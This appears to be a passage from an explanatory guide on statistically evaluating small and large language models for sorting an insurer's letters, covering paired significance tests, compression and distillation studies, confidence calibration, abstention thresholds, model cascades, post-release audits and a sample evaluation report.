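The small model scores 72% and the large one 80%. McNemar's test uses only the 44 letters that exactly one model got right. The large model got 30 of these right and the small one 14. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got a given letter right, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

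If the insurer had treated the two scores as results from separate sets of letters, the probability would have been about 6%, and it might have dismissed the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that standard errors calculated separately for each model overstate the uncertainty of the difference. Pairing can make even a small test useful if nearly all the disagreements go one way. In a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), of 20 problems, a new method solves 8 that the old one misses and fails on 1 that the old one solves. The probability of a split this uneven arising by chance is about 4%.

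This test shows that the large model is more accurate on unusual letters, which is not enough to show that the small one is more brittle. For that, the insurer needs an ordinary and an unusual version of each letter, and must compare the two losses. Let

dᵢ = (small model's loss on letter i) − (large model's loss on letter i)

where a loss is 1 if the model gets only the ordinary version right, −1 if it gets only the unusual version right, and 0 otherwise. The average of dᵢ is the extra brittleness of the small model, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √n.

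In the earlier test of familiar and new letters, the small model lost 7 points more than the large one, with an interval of about −1 to 15 if their errors were independent. If 12 of the 200 pairs affected both models in the same way, dᵢ is 1 for 30 pairs, −1 for 16 and 0 for the rest. The difference is still 7 points, but the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 14, so the insurer has some evidence that the small model lost more.

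The same calculation works with several runs per letter if the score for each letter is the share of runs the model gets right, instead of 1 or 0. Repeated runs are especially important for reasoning models. *When LLMs get significantly worse* cites a finding that the measured accuracy of reasoning models can differ by up to 9% after a software change that should have had no effect.

### Four sizes with the same training

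Ren, Wang and colleagues applied several of these controls in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026). They fine-tuned four Qwen3 models, with 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, on the same 20,480 mathematics problems. The models had previously received only general training. Each problem came with a long worked solution by Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions with a correct answer. They trained every model on the full set eight times with the same settings.

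The table gives accuracy before and after this training. The first two tests are in mathematics. The others cover programming, science, broad knowledge and following exact instructions, none of which the training included.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 58.9% → 56.2% | 70.8% → 86.2% | 76.8% → 90.1% | 77.8% → 95.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7% → 5.0% | 11.0% → 30.7% | 12.0% → 47.7% | 14.7% → 66.0% |
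| LiveCodeBench | 9.1% → 7.0% | 20.6% → 24.4% | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 14.3% → 9.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 41.8% → 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.0% → 33.7% | 35.5% → 64.8% | 55.2% → 69.5% | 61.8% → 74.4% |
| IFEval | 35.0% → 33.7% | 49.2% → 47.7% | 54.8% → 56.6% | 64.2% → 68.9% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the 1.7B model gained little or lost ground on every test, and that it copied the length of the solutions without learning the method. Their scores mostly support this, with one clear exception on MMLU-Pro, where the 1.7B model gained 11.7 points, nearly as many as the 14B model's 12.6. Larger models also didn't always gain more, since the 4B model gained the most on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

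Many of the smallest model's failures may come from not finishing its answers. The limit was 32,768 tokens, and after training its answers averaged 28,000 to 30,000 on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. The 14B model's answers averaged 9,000 on GPQA Diamond. In one example, the smallest model repeated the same check of three numbers dozens of times until it reached the limit. Its score of 9.4% on GPQA Diamond is also far below the 25% expected from guessing. Not finishing is still a failure, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

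The researchers also trained the 1.7B model on the same problems with only the short final solutions. It scored 27.1% on GPQA Diamond, 35.6% on MMLU-Pro and 40.6% on IFEval, all higher than when it was trained on the long solutions. The GPQA Diamond score is close to what guessing would give, so that improvement may mean only that the model now finished its answers. Even so, the same training data may not suit every model size equally well. The main experiment shows how models of different sizes respond to one method, and a method designed for the smallest model might help it more.

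The comparison also depends on when in training the models are tested. After 20 of the 640 training steps, the 14B model's score on LiveCodeBench had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%, while the 1.7B model's had risen from 9.1% to 11.5%. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that the training harmed large models and helped small ones. Only the 14B model had repeated runs with different seeds, so we don't know how much chance affected the other results.

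Ren and colleagues add that a model's ability depends on what it learned before fine-tuning as well as on its number of parameters. In another experiment, they trained models on long solutions to a number puzzle. The 20B-parameter InternLM2.5 gained less than 1 point on MATH-500, while the 4B-parameter Qwen3 gained 13.

The study is strong evidence that these smaller models gained less from the same mathematics training, at least in mathematics. It is only indirect evidence about brittleness, because it measured how much training in one subject helps in others. A model can gain nothing from extra training and still cope well with unusual versions of tasks it already knows.

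### What compression changes

Developers can also compress an existing model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory without reducing the number of parameters. They often report almost no loss in performance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists 17 such claims and compares models' answers question by question in 1,707 cases. The typical share of questions on which the result changed was about five times the net change in accuracy.

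Suppose the insurer's model is tested on 1,000 letters before and after compression. The compressed model fails on 30 letters that the original got right and succeeds on 20 that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, but the results for 50 letters have changed. If the 30 new failures are all on executors' letters, the compressed model has a new weakness that barely shows in its overall accuracy.

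Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that two models are equivalent. The insurer should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, then check that the whole interval falls below that limit. Here the interval for the loss runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points. If the insurer's limit is 2 points, it can't yet claim that the compressed model is good enough, even though the measured loss is only 1 point.

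### What distillation loses

A distilled student model may match its teacher's score without keeping the teacher's other abilities. In the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (April 2026), Wang argues that developers too often assume the student has kept them. The abilities at risk include knowing when not to answer, choosing good evidence and handling rare cases. Wang wants every paper on distillation to state which of these matter for the intended use, what the student lost and why the loss is acceptable. A narrow, low-risk task might need only a short statement.

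The strongest figures in the paper come from MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled models of program code. It changes a program without changing what the program does, then compares the student's behaviour with the teacher's. Under deliberate attack, some students with good ordinary accuracy lost up to 285% more performance than their teachers. At that extreme, a student would lose 38.5 points if its teacher lost 10. The tests also found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. These figures are worst cases, and Wang accepts that a student may differ from its teacher because it corrects the teacher's mistakes.

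A student model may perform differently from its teacher because it is smaller, because it was distilled, or both. Separating these effects requires a third model of the student's size, trained on the same data but without a teacher. The gap between this model and the student is the effect of distillation. Comparing the third model with a directly trained model of the teacher's size would show the effect of size.

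Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 language models in *aiXamine*. They report that one kind of distillation, in which the student learns only from its teacher's answers, without correction on answers of its own, cut a model's score for resisting misleading changes to questions from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. The two models have the same base architecture, so size can't explain the fall. However, guessing would be right about half the time on some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, so a score as low as 2.6 may partly reflect answers in a form that the marking did not accept.

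Training settings can matter more than distillation itself. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled 8B Llama models into 1B students, with three seeds for each setting. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. At the lower rate, students' average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With one of the two training objectives, students scored 71% to 73% on the tasks they were trained for at either rate, so readers could not tell from that score which students had lost other abilities.

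Ren and colleagues used the higher learning rate for all four model sizes. Their models and data were different, so the rate may not have had the same effect, but a fair comparison would try several learning rates at each size.

### What distillation can improve

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (May 2026), Lu and Liu compared a distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher. They applied distillation during the model's first, general training. The student learned partly from the actual next token and partly from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. They trained the comparison model on the same text in the same order, starting from the same seed.

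The main student model had 1.7B parameters and learned from 50 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers paired it with 24 teachers in turn and measured its perplexity on new educational web text and on 11 other collections, including court judgments, program code and medical questions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest improvement was 8.9% on the other collections, compared with 4.3% on the educational text. One teacher smaller than the student made it 0.3% worse on the educational text but 1.6% better on the other collections.

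Some of this difference would appear without distillation. When Lu and Liu trained ordinary 1.7B models on 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, perplexity fell by about 7% on familiar text and 11% on the other collections. At that ratio, a 4.2% improvement on familiar text should come with about 6% on the others. The distilled student that did best on the other collections improved by 4.2% on familiar text and 8.9% on the others. This rough calculation uses rounded figures, but it suggests that the student had positive effective robustness, measured in perplexity instead of accuracy.

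A better teacher did not always help more. The gain on other text was largest with an 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, and fell to 7.2% with an 8B teacher trained on 300 billion. With an 8B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, students from 0.7B to 8B improved by 5.3% to 7.3% on other text, with no steady trend by size.

These results are compatible with Wang's argument, because distillation can improve a small model and still leave it without some of its teacher's abilities. The method also matters. Lu and Liu's students were trained on full probabilities throughout their general training, while many commercial students are trained on finished answers in a narrower field. Low perplexity on court judgments also doesn't show that a model can decide a difficult case correctly.

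### The effect of size itself

Under these controls, size has a clearer effect on accuracy than on brittleness. Larger models of the same family usually start with higher accuracy, and in Ren and colleagues' experiment they gained more from the same mathematics training. Both are good reasons to expect fewer errors on unusual inputs. There is much less evidence that small models lose more than their ordinary accuracy predicts. For image classifiers, ordinary accuracy explained the larger models' entire advantage. For language models, results on reworded questions were mixed. Smaller models often fell further short on chained problems, but training to reason changed those results greatly.

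In a decisive experiment, a researcher would train models of many sizes on the same data, with several runs of each size, and test them all on new pairs of ordinary and unusual questions. The researcher would then fit β to the results and check whether the small models lie below it. A first attempt could use the Pythia models mentioned earlier, but that set stops at 410M parameters. Until someone does this with larger models, an evaluator who compares one small commercial model with one large one can show which is better on the tested inputs, but can't attribute the difference to size.

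## Deciding where a model may be used

An insurer that only wants its letters sorted has to decide which letters the model may sort alone and what should happen to the rest. It does not need to know whether the model's size caused its errors.

### Setting minimums before the test

The insurer should set a minimum accuracy for each kind of letter before it sees any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick a minimum that the favoured model happens to meet. One way to choose the figure is to compare the model with the alternative, which here is a clerk. Let a be the model's accuracy on one kind of letter, e the clerk's error rate on it, h the cost of having the clerk sort one letter, and L the cost of misdirecting one. The model's errors cost (1 − a)L per letter and the clerk costs h + eL. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, it is worth using only if

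a ≥ 1 − e − h/L

Suppose a clerk costs £2 a letter and misdirects 1% of ordinary letters and 5% of unusual ones. If a misdirected letter still costs £10 when ordinary and £500 when unusual, the minimum accuracy is 79% for ordinary letters and 94.6% for unusual ones. Both models easily meet the minimum on ordinary letters, but even the large model, at 85%, falls short on unusual ones.

The lower end of the score's confidence interval should meet the minimum, not just the score itself. A model would have to sort at least 54 unusual letters without error to show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is above 94.6%. An insurer with only 20 unusual letters therefore can't approve any model for them, even one that sorts all 20 correctly. If nobody has tested the model on a kind of letter, there is no lower limit for its accuracy on that kind, so the insurer should treat it as a fail.

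### Letting the model decline

A model can abstain from answering and leave the case to a person or a stronger model, usually when its confidence is below a set threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines two measures of how well this works. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

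Suppose the small model sorts 1,000 live letters, of which a tenth are unusual, and makes 96 errors. Ranking the letters by its confidence might give this curve:

| Letters answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% |

The error rate would be about 9.6% in every row if the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct. If confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the model could answer only the 904 letters it gets right and make no errors. The area under the curve summarises all the thresholds in one number (lower is better), but the insurer will use only one threshold, so the error rate at that threshold matters more.

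The curve is an average, so it may not show that the model does badly on one kind of letter. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that controls the error rate for separate groups of inputs.

A limit on errors is also not enough, because a model could meet it by declining almost everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore set a minimum share of inputs to answer as well as a maximum error rate. Their procedure either guarantees both, at a stated level of confidence, or approves no threshold. In 1,024 simulated settings it never broke a guarantee, but it approved a threshold in only 8 of them. A version given the exact change in the mix of inputs approved one in 583. When the researchers moved from SQuAD to questions about news articles, the procedure approved no threshold.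 The guarantee assumes that every kind of input in the new setting also appeared in the old one, so it would not cover an insurer's first letters about pet policies.

### Whether confidence survives a shift

Abstention is useful only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and on unusual inputs it may not be. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers on increasingly damaged photographs, and cancer detectors on images from a different hospital system. As the images shifted further from the training data, the classifiers' results fell further below the best possible, because abstaining no longer removed the hard cases.

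When small language models state their confidence as a number, that number is a poor guide to whether their answers are right, even without a shift in the inputs. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models of 0.5B to 14B parameters on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, even when its accuracy was close to guessing. The AUC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was near 0.5, the level of guessing, for models below 2B parameters, and the best results were only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right but had an AUC of 0.51.

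Shen then used 200 questions from each test to look for a threshold that would keep the error rate among answers below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, all with Qwen2.5 7B or 14B. None had one for a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions is a small sample.

The thresholds also failed on another test. Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to five models' answers on TruthfulQA, and all five exceeded the 20% limit. Qwen2.5 14B exceeded it by 1.3 points, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B by about 30 points. TruthfulQA is harder, so more errors were expected, but a useful confidence score would have made the models decline more often. Four of the five still answered over 95% of the questions.

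Small models do better when researchers measure confidence in another way. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked models to judge their own answers and used the probabilities behind the judgement, not a number the model wrote down. They tested five models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-4.1, on questions ranging from general knowledge to medical entrance exams. Smaller models were less accurate, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. On the medical questions, the best AUC was 0.74 for Ministral 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. (These are the best of nine scoring methods on the same questions, so both are probably a little flattering.)

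A model can have a good AUC and still be too inaccurate to use. Ministral got only 19% of the medical questions right, compared with 45% for GPT-4.1. If each model answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, Ministral would be right about 41% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 66%. These estimates assume that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

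Other comparisons by size are mixed. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that the smaller models in one family were severely overconfident in what they stated, while the 70B model was not. But its other measures of confidence did not improve steadily with size. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found a mild improvement with size on reworded questions, though it was often inconsistent between models and methods. Training can also help. *CALIBER* (2026) trained 7B and 30B models to report their confidence on mathematics problems. At both sizes, their confidence also became more accurate on science and trivia questions, though errors remained.

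*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold set mostly on ordinary letters may therefore let through too many wrong answers on unusual ones, so the insurer should draw a separate curve for unusual letters.

### How often strong models guess

The strongest models also differ widely in how reliable their confidence is. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate one did not have the most reliable confidence. Several scored worse than a random guesser that states its true chance of being right.

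*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always guessed would score 100%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

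If partial answers count as refusals, the October figures give one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Opus 5.5's accuracy here is calculated from its net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
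| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon. Opus 5.5 is the better choice only if a right answer does more than about 1.7 times as much good as a wrong answer does harm.

Small models can have a low guess rate too. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, with 1 billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. But a model that knows very little can also reach a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

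For models that choose from fixed options and give each a probability, Artificial Analysis uses a score that combines the two:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% earns 99.5 points. A wrong answer earns 9.5 points at 90% but 32 at 60%. The score is the average benefit, across all possible thresholds, of letting the model answer when p is above the threshold and sending the case elsewhere when p is below it. This score would suit an insurer that has not yet chosen its threshold.

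### The insurer's hand-over rule

The insurer could also use a separate detector to send unusual letters to the large model. Supporters of small models recommend this arrangement, among others. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) calls such a chain of models a cascade and cites one that cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

Suppose a tenth of the letters are unusual, and the detector flags 70% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. The large model then receives 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 5%, or 11.5%, of all letters. Accuracy is

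- on ordinary letters, 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 96.0%
- on unusual letters, 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 40%, or 71.5%
- overall, 93.5%, compared with 90.4% for the small model alone and 94.0% for the large one.

This assumes that each model is as accurate on flagged letters as on unflagged letters of the same kind. If the detector misses the subtlest unusual letters and the small model gets only 20% of the missed letters right, overall accuracy is 92.9%. If it misses mostly easy ones and the small model gets 70% right, accuracy is 94.4%, which is better than using the large model for every letter. The insurer can check the assumption by running both models on all its test letters and scoring flagged and unflagged ones separately.

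Suppose that half the unusual letters are of a new kind, such as letters about pet policies, and that the detector treats these like ordinary letters, flagging only 5% of them. If the models are as accurate on them as on other unusual letters, the system gets 42% of the new kind right, and overall accuracy falls to 92.0%. If all the unusual letters were of the new kind, overall accuracy would be 90.6%, hardly better than the small model alone.

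Accuracy also makes the cascade look better than it is when some errors cost more than others. The table uses the same detector and the clerk described earlier, and includes the clerk's time but not the cost of running the models.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 letters if an unusual error costs £500 | If it costs £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 90.4% | £30,360 | £6,360 |
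| Small model, flagged letters to large model | 93.5% | £14,610 | £3,210 |
| Large model alone | 94.0% | £7,950 | £1,950 |
| Large model, flagged letters to clerk | 94.9% | £4,660 | £1,460 |
| Clerks alone | 98.6% | £4,590 | £2,590 |

The cascade is only half a point less accurate than the large model, but its errors cost nearly twice as much at £500, because the 30% of unusual letters that the detector misses go to the weaker model. At that price, clerks should keep sorting everything. At £100, the large model with clerks handling flagged letters is cheapest, provided it costs less than about £1.13 a letter to run.

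### After release

The insurer should audit a random sample of all letters, including those the detector did not flag and those on which the model was confident. Clerks should sort them without seeing the model's answers. The insurer would need to audit about 2,250 letters to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in overall accuracy from 93.5% to 92.0%. It will learn of the problem much sooner if it also asks the clerks to mark any letter that fits none of the tested kinds. If the new kind makes up 5% of the post, a sample of 100 letters has a 99% chance of containing at least one such letter.

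Changes in the mix of inputs are easier to monitor, because nobody has to know the right answers. With 10,000 letters a month, the share flagged should normally stay within about 0.6 points of 11.5%. When the new kind of letter replaced half the unusual ones, that share fell to 8.3%, so an alarm that responded only to increases would have missed the change. If the new letters had been added to the existing mix, the share would have fallen only to about 11.2%, which is within the normal range, so monitoring the mix can't replace the random audit.

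Some events should lead to a new test even if the audits look normal:

- the supplier changes or compresses the model, or the insurer changes the instructions
- the insurer adds a product, an office or a new way to send letters
- the share of any kind of letter doubles
- an audit result for any kind falls below its minimum
- someone finds a way to profit from a misdirected letter.

Retraining on the new letters may fix the failure, but it can also make the model worse at what it already does well. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for models that choose between fixed options, is designed to accept an update only if accuracy improves on the new inputs without falling on earlier ones. To apply this rule, the insurer has to keep its old test letters and hold back some of the new ones from training.

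### A one-page report

An evaluation report should show someone who did not run the evaluation what the decision depends on. The example below is for the large model, assuming that clerks sort the flagged letters and an unusual error costs £500.

| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed use | Sorting customers' letters by department; about 10% unusual |
| System | Exact versions of the model and detector, instructions, settings, hand-over rule |
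| Minimums, with date set | 79% for ordinary letters, 94.6% for unusual ones; set before testing |
| Model's results by kind | Ordinary: 931 of 980 right (93.5% to 96.2%), pass. Unusual: 17 of 20 right (64% to 95%), not shown to pass |
| Stress tests | For each: how the cases were chosen, how many, and the loss compared with ordinary letters |
| Expected cost | £4,660 per 1,000 letters, compared with £4,590 for clerks alone |
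| Not tested | Handwritten letters, letters in Welsh, pet policies, attempts to deceive the model |
| Decision | Clerks continue to sort all letters; reconsider if the detector finds 80% of unusual ones |
| Checks if approved later | 100 random letters a week, share flagged each month, letters returned by departments |
| Approval ends | After 12 months, or at any event that calls for a new test |

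If the detector found 80% of unusual letters, the cost would fall to about £4,180, leaving about 40p a letter to run the system. The entry for untested conditions should be more specific than "unusual inputs", so that a clerk can recognise such a letter when it arrives and send it to a person.
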